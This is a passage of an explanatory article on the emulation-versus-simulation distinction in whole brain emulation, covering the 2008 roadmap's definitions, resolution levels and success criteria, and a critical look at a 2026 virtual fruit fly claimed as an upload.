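# Emulation versus simulation of brains: the Sandberg–Bostrom distinction

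## What the roadmap means by emulation and simulation

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed way of running a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to record its parts and connections, and build from that record a model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. No one has done this for a human brain. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report by two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The roadmap, as it is usually called, describes the technologies the project would need and the places where it might fail.

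The roadmap grew out of a workshop the institute hosted in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology discussed what would have to happen to make whole brain emulation feasible. They set aside the philosophy of mind, personal identity and ethics because they thought those discussions would go better once people understood the brain better. The distinction between emulation and simulation suits that decision because it concerns mechanism. One can ask whether a model works the way a brain does without first settling whether the model would be conscious.

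### Two definitions in prose

Sandberg and Bostrom draw the distinction twice on the same page, in different words. Under one version, which might be called the causal definition, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. These dynamics are the rules by which the system's inner states and inputs produce its next inner states. An emulation succeeds if it also produces the same outward behaviour as the original, possibly at a different speed.

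A few lines later, Sandberg and Bostrom define the two terms by which properties of the system a model has, and they use this definition for the rest of the roadmap. An emulation is a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties, and a simulation is a model that has only some of them.

The two definitions are not equivalent. On the causal definition, a model that gets a system's outward results right by copying its inner workings is an emulation. It also does everything a simulation does, so emulations are a special kind of simulation. On the properties definition, nothing can be both, because an emulation has all the relevant properties and a simulation has only some of them.

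The two definitions also differ over models that fall short. Suppose a model has a brain's wiring right but the behaviour of its synapses wrong, and its output is poor as a result. It is a simulation under the properties definition, but it has no obvious category under the causal definition because it matches neither the brain's results nor its dynamics. Many real brain models are partial in this way, which is a good reason to classify them by the properties definition. The classification then depends on which properties count as "relevant", and that depends on what the model is for. The causal definition is still a useful reminder of why the properties matter: an emulation should behave like the original because the same inner causes are at work.

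### The computer emulator and three narrower terms

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another. An emulator of an old games console, for example, stores the values that the console's memory and processor registers would hold. It reads each of the game's instructions in turn and changes those values as the console's processor would have. If the player presses a different button, the values change differently and so does the game. A video of someone playing would show the same pictures for that one session, but pressing buttons would not affect it.

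The emulator leaves out the console's electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that modelling the circuits too would be possible but inefficient, and would add little to the functions anyone cares about. For a computer, the relevant properties are usually the bits in memory and how the machine processes them. Even so, the right level of detail can vary within one machine. If someone only wants the answer to a calculation, the host processor can do the arithmetic directly and skip the original system's maths routines, but an analogue video effect may need a detailed model of the electronics.

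The analogy also supports an argument that brain emulation is possible in principle. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and any Turing machine can be imitated by another. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is such a function, some program computes it. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this does not make the computation feasible in practice. Two programs can also compute the same function in different ways, so a program that only reproduced the brain's responses to stimuli might be just a simulation. An emulation has to compute the function that takes each brain state to the next.

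The analogy between computers and brains is weakest when it comes to separating levels of description. Engineers designed computers so that small variations in voltage would not change the bits, and they specified how the bits should behave. Neuroscientists have no such specification for the brain, and they do not yet know whether it has a level of description that is similarly unaffected by the details below it.

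Sandberg and Bostrom derive three terms from the analogy, each narrower than the one before. A brain emulator is software, perhaps helped by dedicated hardware, that models a brain's states and how they change in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, meaning its experiences. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. Only the second and third terms imply consciousness. The roadmap's table of success criteria also uses "person emulation" in a different sense, for a model that can fill a social role, such as a job.

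### The formal footnote

A footnote in the roadmap gives a stricter version, which Sandberg and Bostrom offer tentatively as what a definition "might be". It treats the original as a system S that moves forward in time steps:

- x(t) is the state of S at time t. For a brain this would be everything, at the chosen level of detail, that bears on what happens next, for instance the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each synapse.
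- I is the input, such as signals from the senses.
- f is the update rule, which takes the present state and the input to the next state: x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)).
- g is the output rule, which reads the output off the state: O(t) = g(x(t)).

The model is a second system T, with its own state X(t), update rule F and output rule G. T simulates S if, given a starting state and the same series of inputs, it produces the same outputs, with some tolerance for both the starting state and the outputs. The simulation is also an emulation if F = f "up to a bijective transformation" of the states.

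A bijection is a relabelling that pairs every state of S with exactly one state of T and leaves none over on either side. Write b(x) for the state of T that goes with state x of S. Then the condition F = f up to a bijection means

F(I, b(x)) = b(f(I, x))

for every state and every input. One can update S and then translate the result into T's labels, or translate first and then update T, and arrive at the same place. The footnote adds the reason for the condition: the internal dynamics are identical, and the similar outputs are not due to the form of G.

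In these symbols it is easy to see how little theory an emulation needs. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the modeller must have the low-level information about the brain and the local rules that change its state from moment to moment, which is to say x at some starting time and f. The modeller need not know why a piece of cortex has the organisation it has, or how f gives rise to intelligence. (They concede that in practice some of this understanding is necessary, if only to recognise which data matter.)

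The footnote's prose defines simulation as matching outputs, but the inequality printed beside it, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁ with X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, is a condition on states. A machine that works very differently inside could match the outputs, whereas the inequality requires T's inner states to stay close to those of S throughout, which already comes close to sharing its dynamics. The inequality also excludes relabelled models, which the bijection is meant to allow. The prose definition is the better one to follow, with the tolerance applied to the outputs.

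### A counter and two models of it

As a small example of the condition, suppose a system S counts input pulses modulo 4, so its state runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. It outputs 1 when the count is 0, and 0 otherwise.

T1 is the same counter with its states relabelled by X = 3 − x. It starts at 3, goes down by one at each pulse, jumps from 0 back to 3, and outputs 1 when its state is 3.

T2's state is a list of every input so far, and its update rule adds the latest input to the end. It counts the pulses in the list only when someone asks for an output, then divides the count by 4 and outputs 1 if there is no remainder.

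Start S at 0 and feed in 1, 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Time | Next input | State of S | State of T1 | State of T2 | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | (empty) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1,1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1,1,0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1,1,0,1 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 3 | 1,1,0,1,1 | 1 |

All three output 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and they would go on agreeing for any other inputs. T1 is an emulation. Updating S and relabelling gives 3 − (x + I), relabelling and then updating T1 gives (3 − x) − I, and these are equal modulo 4. (T1 is also a case that the printed inequality would throw out: at time 0 the two states are 0 and 3, as far apart as they can be.)

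T2 simulates S but does not emulate it. T2's lists grow without limit and S has only four states, so there is no bijection between their states. T2's update rule is also nothing like counting. Its outputs match those of S because of the output rule, G, and the footnote's definition of emulation excludes matches that are due to the form of G.

This verdict depends on requiring the map to be a bijection. If a many-to-one map were allowed, we could map each of T2's lists to the number of pulses in it, modulo 4. Adding a pulse to the list would then raise the mapped value by one, modulo 4, just as a pulse does to the state of S. Under this map, T2 would follow the update rule of S exactly, so it would count as an emulation.

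Like T2, any deterministic machine that matches the outputs of S for every possible series of inputs has a many-to-one map to S that respects the updates. If two input histories leave the machine in the same state, any further inputs will produce the same outputs after both. S must then also be in the same state after both histories, because any two different counts in S eventually lead to different outputs. Each state the machine can reach therefore corresponds to exactly one state of S. If all such maps were allowed, every perfect simulation of the counter would also be an emulation, and the distinction would vanish.

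Yet a strict bijection rules out too much. Suppose we add to T1 a clock that records how many steps have passed and affects nothing else. The clock gives T1 infinitely many states, which breaks the bijection, although the counter inside is still an emulation. Software emulators do a lot of bookkeeping of this sort. T1 with a clock seems to differ from T2 in how much the map has to compute. The map for T1 only has to ignore the clock, while the map for T2 has to do the counting that T2 put off. A workable condition would permit maps that discard extra variables and forbid maps that carry out the system's own computation, but the footnote contains no such rule, and a precise one would be hard to write. Anyone who claims that a model is an emulation should at least say which model states correspond to which brain states.

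### Chaos and noise

Sandberg and Bostrom themselves raise another difficulty with the strict definition. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate. If errors grow tenfold every second, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately keeps the model and the system in agreement for only one more second. No real measurement is exact, so even a model of a chaotic system with a perfect update rule will eventually drift outside any fixed tolerance. It then fails as a simulation, and therefore as an emulation, which the footnote defines as a kind of simulation. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics and is not strictly simulable.

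Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, measured how fast this happens in a detailed model of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They first removed all randomness by fixing the sequence of random numbers, then gave one neuron a single extra spike. The activity of the whole circuit diverged from its original course. A tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect. They then switched the randomness back on and restarted the circuit twice from the same saved state. Within 20 milliseconds, the two runs had reached more than half of their eventual divergence.

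So this model could not strictly simulate itself, and if living cortex is similar, neither could a brain restarted from an identical state. It would make no sense to hold an emulation to a standard that the original fails. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a softer definition may be possible, in which the error in the model or its parameters is smaller than the brain's own noise, so that in practice nobody could tell the model's course from one the original might have taken. Their properties definition already allows emulations to differ from the original and from each other because of noise or chaos, as long as they stay within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances.

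That seems the right kind of answer, but the comparison with noise needs to be more precise. Suppose a device counts pulses but misses 10% of them at random, while a model of it misses 15%. On any single pulse, this difference is small compared with the randomness, and the device could have produced any total the model does. But over a thousand pulses, the device will count about 900, give or take ten or so, and the model about 850. A steady bias doesn't average out over time, as noise partly does. The model therefore has to match how often the original does each thing, over as long a run as the purpose requires.

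Noise in the brain also doesn't excuse an emulation's errors where the brain is reliable. Nolte and colleagues fed their circuit weak input like that which the cortex receives from the thalamus, the brain's main relay for the senses. Despite its chaotic dynamics, the circuit briefly produced spikes that repeated from trial to trial with millisecond precision. If real cortex does the same, an emulation that produced those spikes at random times would be wrong.

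### Other uses of the two words

The terms are much less settled outside this literature. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopt the 2008 distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but note that even among people who work on brain models, many treat the terms as synonyms. In early commercial computing, the two differed partly in equipment. *Emulation Techniques on the RCA Spectra Series*, a paper on a line of 1960s mainframes, describes an emulator as a package of special hardware and software that ran about ten times faster than a simulator program. The glossary of the engineering association NAFEMS includes a definition that counts any model as an emulation if it takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as the system it models, so T2 would qualify.

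Climate scientists nearly reverse the roadmap's usage. Their simulations are runs of large physical models of the atmosphere and oceans, and their emulators are statistical stand-ins for those models that need less computation. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, built an emulator that takes a figure for global warming and generates monthly maps of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind. They state that such emulators typically aim to match the statistics of the physical model's output and do not attempt to reproduce the dynamics of the climate. In the roadmap's terms, their emulator is a simulation. They also judge its errors small relative to the climate model's own variability, a standard much like the one in the softer definition of emulation. But they apply this standard only to outputs, so a model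 can meet it whatever its update rule.

In neuroscience, *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) uses "emulator" for a model trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour from recordings. Mitelut argues that a sufficiently accurate emulator could reproduce the animal's behaviour, and even its conscious states, without any explanation of the mechanism. This reverses the roadmap's usage less than climate science does, since Mitelut expects a model that predicts both neural activity and behaviour to capture the brain's causal pathways implicitly. By the 2008 definition, such a model would be an emulation only if its learned rule matched the brain's own update rule at the level of the recordings, which accurate prediction of behaviour would not be enough to establish.

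## Choosing the level of detail and the success criterion

An emulation has all the relevant properties of the original, so judging whether a model is one requires knowing how finely it describes the brain and what it is supposed to achieve. Sandberg and Bostrom use a numbered scale for each and call the steps on both scales "levels", so a "level 4 emulation" could be a network of spiking neurons or a model that behaves like a typical member of its species. Using "resolution level" for the detail and "success criterion" for the achievement is safer.

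### The eleven resolution levels

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the scale of detail from one by John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds to the one before it. The last column gives their 2008 estimate of the computing power needed to model a human brain at each level, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS).

| Level | Name | What it represents or adds | FLOPS (2008) |
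|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | One module per brain area, with wiring common to the species | no estimate |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds firing properties, firing states and changing synaptic states | 10¹⁸ |
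| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages | 10²² |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins assemble into larger units | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those units lie and the cell's inner geometry | 10³⁰ |
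| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the position and random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate |

More detailed models need far more computing power but less theory about the brain. The most detailed ones rely on basic mechanics, which physicists understand well. A level 1 model, the coarsest, requires someone to know what each part of the brain computes, and an emulation is supposed to work without that knowledge.

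At level 4, a typical model neuron adds up its inputs and fires a spike when the total crosses a threshold. Level 3 averages the spikes into a rate, which discards their timing. Timing probably matters, because some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. People also recognise what they see too quickly for neurons to average a rate.

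Many level 4 models treat each neuron as a single point. At level 5 the modeller divides each cell's branches into compartments, short stretches where the voltage is nearly uniform, and calculates the currents that flow through each compartment's ion channels and into its neighbours. The case for this extra work is that a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input, interact in non-linear ways, so parts of a single cell can act like a small network, which a point neuron cannot reproduce.

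Level 6 adds chemistry. Neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, can shift a network from one pattern of firing to another without changing its wiring. About 200 chemical species help change the strength of synapses, but many of them may perform the same few core functions in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of variables per synapse would very likely cover most of what experimenters have observed.

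### Which level does the brain need?

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level from 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suspected that emulations would need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first. They thought most of the work could move to level 4 or 5 once builders had learned what they could leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what distinguishes one brain from another, but that capturing all the effects of ion channels, internal chemical signals and random synaptic release would probably take level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individuality at level 5.

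The workshop's consensus on the required level of detail was the opinion of a few specialists, and no one has yet replaced it with a measurement. Sandberg (2014) used it for his forecasts in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drawing the required level at random from a distribution centred on electrophysiology with a variance of one level. Most respondents to a later survey of neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?*, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not molecular detail. That favours the workshop's range, or even its coarse end. But the respondents reached no consensus on the critical scale, and a majority ruled out only features at the atomic level or below.

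For levels 4 to 6, the workshop agreed on a scanning resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, that is, 5-nanometre pixels on slices 50 nanometres thick. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and so are the necks of the spines on which many synapses sit. A human brain contains about 10²¹ volume elements of this size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan with elements of nearly the same volume would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). At the time of their report, the largest piece of human cortex imaged at synaptic resolution was about a cubic millimetre, and its scan took up 1.4 petabytes, less than a millionth of their estimate for the whole brain.

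Even a perfect scan of this kind would mostly record shape. Many synapses are "silent" because their membranes lack a certain receptor, and in an electron micrograph they look the same as working ones. A scan that traces every connection can therefore still miss properties that a level 5 model needs, or even a level 4 one.

### Computing estimates, 2008 and 2025

The 2008 figures come from multiplying the number of things to update by the operations per update and the updates per second. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which gives 10²² operations a second. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and 100 metabolites in each, which gives 10²⁵. For level 4, they assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which gives 10¹⁹, but they print 10¹⁸. They call these order-of-magnitude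 estimates and "quite debatable". On their printed figures, moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing by ten million.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to run two kinds of model. The simpler one uses point neurons (level 4), and the other gives every neuron five compartments with explicit ion channels, a sparse version of level 5. They conclude that one modern graphics processor (GPU) could run a worm or fruit fly brain, that a mouse brain would need a small cluster, and that a human brain would need a very large one. In the report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they put the human brain at about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. These estimates are rough. For the mouse, the summary gives 5 to 10 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOPS), while the full report gives about 0.1 petaFLOPS.

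The 2025 figure for a human brain is a thousand times lower than the 2008 figure for level 5 because it assumes a less detailed model, not because brains have turned out to be easier to model. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues allowed at most five per neuron, though they warn that highly detailed models might need hundreds.

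On their assumptions, raw speed is no longer the main obstacle. They calculate that xAI's cluster of 100,000 GPUs could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOPS at the low numerical precision they assume. Moving data is harder, because peak processing speed has grown threefold every two years and the speed of connections between chips only 1.4-fold. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though by less in dense, highly active networks.

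A simulation's size is a poor guide to its resolution. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a model from Fudan University in which 14,000 GPUs simulated 86 billion neurons. Its equations for spiking neurons belong to level 4, but the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show a single neuron. Their data on that brain were closer to level 2. It seems best to assign a model to the finest level at which data from the brain constrain it, even if its equations could represent finer detail.

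### The success criteria, from 1a to 6c

The roadmap's three lowest success criteria require only collections of data, not a running emulation. Criterion 1a is a parts list of every kind of object at some size scale, with its properties and interactions. Criterion 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan of a brain. Criterion 2 combines the two into a database of the objects in that brain. Sandberg and Bostrom regard all three as useful milestones but not, properly speaking, as successful brain emulations.

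Criterion 3, "functional brain emulation", is the first to require a running model. The model must simulate the objects in the database accurately enough to produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. To meet criterion 4, it must show the species' full range of behaviour and full capacity to learn. At criterion 5, the model's activity must resemble that of one particular brain more than that of any other, and the model must keep most of that brain's memories and skills. If the original was a familiar animal, people who knew the animal should be able to recognise it in the model.

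Sandberg and Bostrom call criterion 4 "species generic brain emulation", although whole brain emulation is supposed to copy a particular brain. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they say that a simulated organism built from general data about its species "would not be a true emulation". The two statements are consistent if the difference is where the data come from. A model that meets criterion 4 still starts from a scan of one brain, but it reproduces only what that brain has in common with others. A model built from species averages might behave just as well, but it would not be an emulation of any brain.

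The last three criteria concern people and minds. Criterion 6a requires the model to be able to fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of some human job. Criterion 6b requires conscious experience of the same kind as the original's, and so assumes that physically different systems can have the same mental states. Criterion 6c requires the model to count as a continuation of the original person. Sandberg and Bostrom list these three for completeness but keep mainly to criteria 1 to 5, because they consider the last three poorly understood and hard to test. They do not claim that 6a, 6b and 6c follow from criterion 5 or from one another.

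The choice of criterion affects how much detail a model needs. Both 2025 hardware scenarios leave out long-term changes in synapses, so the models they describe could not form new memories. Such a model might meet criterion 3, but it would fail criterion 4 however accurately it simulated each spike. Sandberg and Bostrom would probably ignore the growth of new neurons in an emulation meant to run for a few days, because that growth takes more than a week to matter. Ignoring it would be less safe in an emulation meant to run for several years.

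### Scale separation

A level 5 model leaves out proteins, but it can still meet criterion 5 if the brain's larger-scale dynamics do not depend on the details of what the proteins are doing. This condition is called scale separation. It can hold when different parts of a system's behaviour occur on scales of size, energy or time that differ by orders of magnitude.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the laser as a typical case of scale separation. Its atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field to produce patterns of light, called modes, that grow and decay. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without following the atoms. Similarly, a computer's logic operations can be simulated without following its electric currents, which is why an emulator can work with bits alone. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so predicting its large-scale flow requires simulating all of the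 small scale. Hillerbrand (2015), in *Explanation Via Micro-reduction*, treats scale separation as a condition for deriving quantities such as temperature or pressure from a description of a system's small parts.

In the brain, the break might come at the synapse, if a simple model of how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the underlying chemistry. It might also come between single molecules and concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could replace neurons with minicolumns, the small columns of cells in the cortex. Stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, which is evidence against models that average over populations, but not against level 4 models, which include individual neurons and their spikes.

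To see what follows if the scales do not separate, let x be the brain's state at some resolution level and let y stand for everything finer. With separation, the next x depends only on the input I and the present x, so there is an update rule for a model to copy. Without it, the rule is

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), y(t))

and two brains with the same x but different y can go on to different states. A model that contains only x then has no complete rule to copy. Its programmers have to put something in place of y, and nothing in x tells them what. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that in this case a simulation at that scale "cannot become an emulation". Better measurements of x would not help.

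The argument applies to one level at a time, so a failure at level 4 is a reason to try level 5. Whole brain emulation would be infeasible if separation failed at every level between the atom and the whole brain, although simulations of particular phenomena could still be useful. A simulation of every particle would plausibly meet most of the criteria, but nobody could run it.

Small details can change what happens later, as the extra spike did in the cortex model of Nolte and colleagues, but this need not rule out emulation. So few molecules take part in the chemistry of a synaptic spine that chance affects the result, but a model might need only the statistics of these events. For a noisy brain, scale separation should therefore mean that I and x fix the probability of each possible next state, and a model can reproduce these probabilities.

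Sandberg and Bostrom expect experiments to show where the separation lies, if it exists. Researchers would model small pieces of nervous system at several resolutions and compare each model with the tissue. A very detailed "gold standard" model could also show how far a simpler one can depart from it before the behaviour changes.

Besides scale separation, the roadmap depends on four other computational assumptions and one from neuroscience:

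- Computability: a Turing machine can compute brain activity, or whatever it cannot compute has no functional effect on behaviour.
- Non-organicism: modellers need to know only the parts and how they interact.
- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at the lowest emulated level well enough to simulate them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that people can actually build could run the result.
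- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body.

Whether brain-centredness holds depends partly on the success criterion. Neurons in the spinal cord learn too, so an emulation with a generic cord might be nearly paralysed for months of its own time while it adapted. That would be a serious failure if the aim was to preserve physical skills, but a smaller one if it was to preserve memories.

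### The problem of relevant properties

The definition of emulation seems to let modellers excuse the absence of any brain property by saying that it was not relevant. Schons concedes that there is "no official list" of what an emulation must include. His own list includes a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with activity. But the hardware scenarios in the 2025 report, which he co-wrote, omit neuromodulation, long-term plasticity and the influence of glia, the brain's main non-neuronal cells. A model that matched either scenario would therefore not be an emulation by his list.

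Fixing the resolution level and the success criterion in advance removes some of this freedom. For example, a laboratory that set out to emulate one mouse's brain at level 5 and to criterion 5 would be committed to modelling ion channels and currents throughout the brain, and to keeping most of what that mouse had learned. The researchers could train the mouse before scanning it and check whether the model retains the trained responses, a test that Sandberg and Bostrom suggest for emulations of insects and snails. If the model failed, the laboratory could not say afterwards that memory was irrelevant, though it could fall back on criterion 3, which is openly a weaker claim.

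The levels and criteria are still somewhat imprecise. A resolution level specifies the kinds of variable in a model but not how many there are, so a neuron modeled with five compartments and one modeled with 10,000 both belong to level 5. Phrases in the criteria such as "substantial range" and "most memories" would need numbers to be applied strictly.

The choice of scale can also become circular, because it depends on which functions count. In the roadmap, scales separate when the larger dynamics are not "functionally sensitive" to the smaller, and a successful emulation need only replicate "computationally relevant functionality". If the only function of interest is whether the brain is asleep or awake, a very coarse model may be enough, and the scales will appear to separate almost anywhere. Naming the criterion beforehand prevents people from choosing the function to suit the result,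 but it does not settle which function they should care about.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question". That seems right only once researchers have fixed the success criterion, and even then experiments are better at showing that a property matters than that it doesn't. If a model fails when researchers remove a property and recovers when they restore it, the property was relevant. If nothing changes, they have learned only that the property made no difference to the functions they tested during the test period. For example, a model that leaves out the formation of new neurons could pass every test for a week and still go wrong in its third month.

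## Testing whether a brain model is an emulation

Once researchers have chosen a resolution level and a success criterion, they have to check whether a particular model meets them. Zanichelli and colleagues offer a checklist for this, based on the causal definition from 2008, under which an emulation matches its target's outputs because it implements the same internal dynamics.

Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on someone's diary. It learns the statistical patterns of the text well enough to write in the diarist's style and express the diarist's views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the trace that the diarist's brain uses, or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain state, so many different brains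 could have produced the same pages.

People invent childhood memories too, so a made-up answer doesn't by itself show that a model is a simulation. An accurate emulation of a diarist who confabulates should confabulate in the same way. But the language model's answer depends on the diary and other people's writing, not on anything the diarist's childhood left in the brain. A longer diary would improve the model's guesses, but they would still depend on written text.

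### A minimum for emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions, from the accuracy of the wiring to the treatment of neuromodulation, and define a "minimal brain emulation" as the least that deserves the name. In the report's online summary, Zanichelli and colleagues state this minimum in words. The model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of synapses;
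- represent a diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons;
- operate at the timescale on which neurons spike.

This list omits plasticity and neuromodulation, which are among the seven dimensions, so a minimal emulation need not be able to learn. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons has stricter requirements for what he calls "biologically faithful" emulation, including neurons with several compartments and a virtual body. In October 2025 he judged that no existing brain model was fully biologically accurate.

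The full report and the online summary differ even on the simplest item on the list, what counts as a "whole brain" model. The report requires at least 90% of the brain's neurons, while the summary requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

A model that meets the minimum requirements is only a candidate emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning how closely the model's predictions match the biological reference, as a separate quantity to measure. This fits poorly with their definition, under which an emulation matches its target's outputs. Suppose a modeller took a complete fly connectome and reversed the sign of every synapse, so that excitatory neurons inhibited their targets and inhibitory neurons excited them. The model would still have the neurons, wiring, cell types and timescale, but its dynamics would be very different from a fly's. The checklist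 is therefore mainly useful for ruling models out.

### Eon's fruit fly

In early March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae, and ate. Andregg (2026), writing for the company in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, then called the fly "a real uploaded animal".

The main brain model was one that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Its neurons are level 4 point neurons of the "leaky integrate-and-fire" type, whose voltage leaks back towards a resting value between inputs. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, every neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

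w = c × s × n

where n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and c is a single constant for the whole brain, which Shiu's team fitted by trial and error. The team inferred the signs from each neuron's likely neurotransmitter.

Schons reports that Shiu's team successfully checked the model against known feeding and grooming circuits in real flies. Nobody had trained the model to feed or groom, so much of the match must have come from its wiring.

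Judged by the 2025 minimum, the Shiu model has the connectome, the point neurons and the timescale. It is weak on cell types, because apart from their wiring its neurons differ only in sign, and Zanichelli and colleagues class a bare division into excitatory and inhibitory as the most basic kind of diversity. The neuron count is borderline. Eon gives 140,000, but Schons puts the number modelled at just over 127,000. If the lower figure is right and the fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, the model covers 91% of them, which passes the full report's threshold and fails the online summary's. (Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 report and holds equity in Eon, as the report's website discloses.)

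Eon's own contribution was to connect this brain to a body. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the system repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates particular sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few selected neurons and converts it into simple commands. Two neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, and oDN1 controls forward speed.
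4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the selected neurons are among the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. In a living fly, the nerve cord helps turn these signals into coordinated leg movements, but Eon's system has no nerve cord. Its walking came from slightly modified controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies. Signals from the brain model could make the body go forward or turn, and the controllers determined how the six legs moved.

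Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the path. But the brain model didn't generate the leg movements, which are the video's most lifelike feature.

The company acknowledged much of this in its technical account. The engineers chose the mappings between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. The visual system's activity was "decorative", with little influence on behaviour. Hunger, hormones, learning and other internal states were largely missing, and the company warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg had also said in the announcement that the motor neurons could not be traced because nobody had scanned the body, and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

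Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" and took it to show how much information the brain's architecture holds. Neither the announcement nor the technical account defines the figure, and a reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree could not work out what it meant. Interpreting it requires knowing which behaviours Eon counted, what it compared them with, and how a fly with the same body but no connectome would have scored. Without that last score, the 91% can't support a conclusion about architecture.

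The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on whole brain emulation, raises a related objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. A body already able to walk and groom can turn noisy or badly timed signals into plausible steps, which hides the brain model's mistakes. The environment may also have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment.

Andregg replied to critics that uploading is not all-or-nothing and has different levels. Models do resemble brains to different degrees. But if taking some structure from a connectome is enough for a partial upload, the Shiu model was one in 2024, before it had a body, and so were many other models that nobody called uploads. "Upload" also suggests that a particular animal has moved into the computer, and there is little reason to think this of a model with uniform neurons and no memories of that animal's life. Under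 the roadmap's properties definition, a model with some but not all of the relevant properties is a simulation. Naming the resolution level and success criterion a model has reached is a better way to express how closely it resembles a brain.

### The digital sphinx

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic behaviour can reveal little about a brain model. They used the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to control a fly's body.

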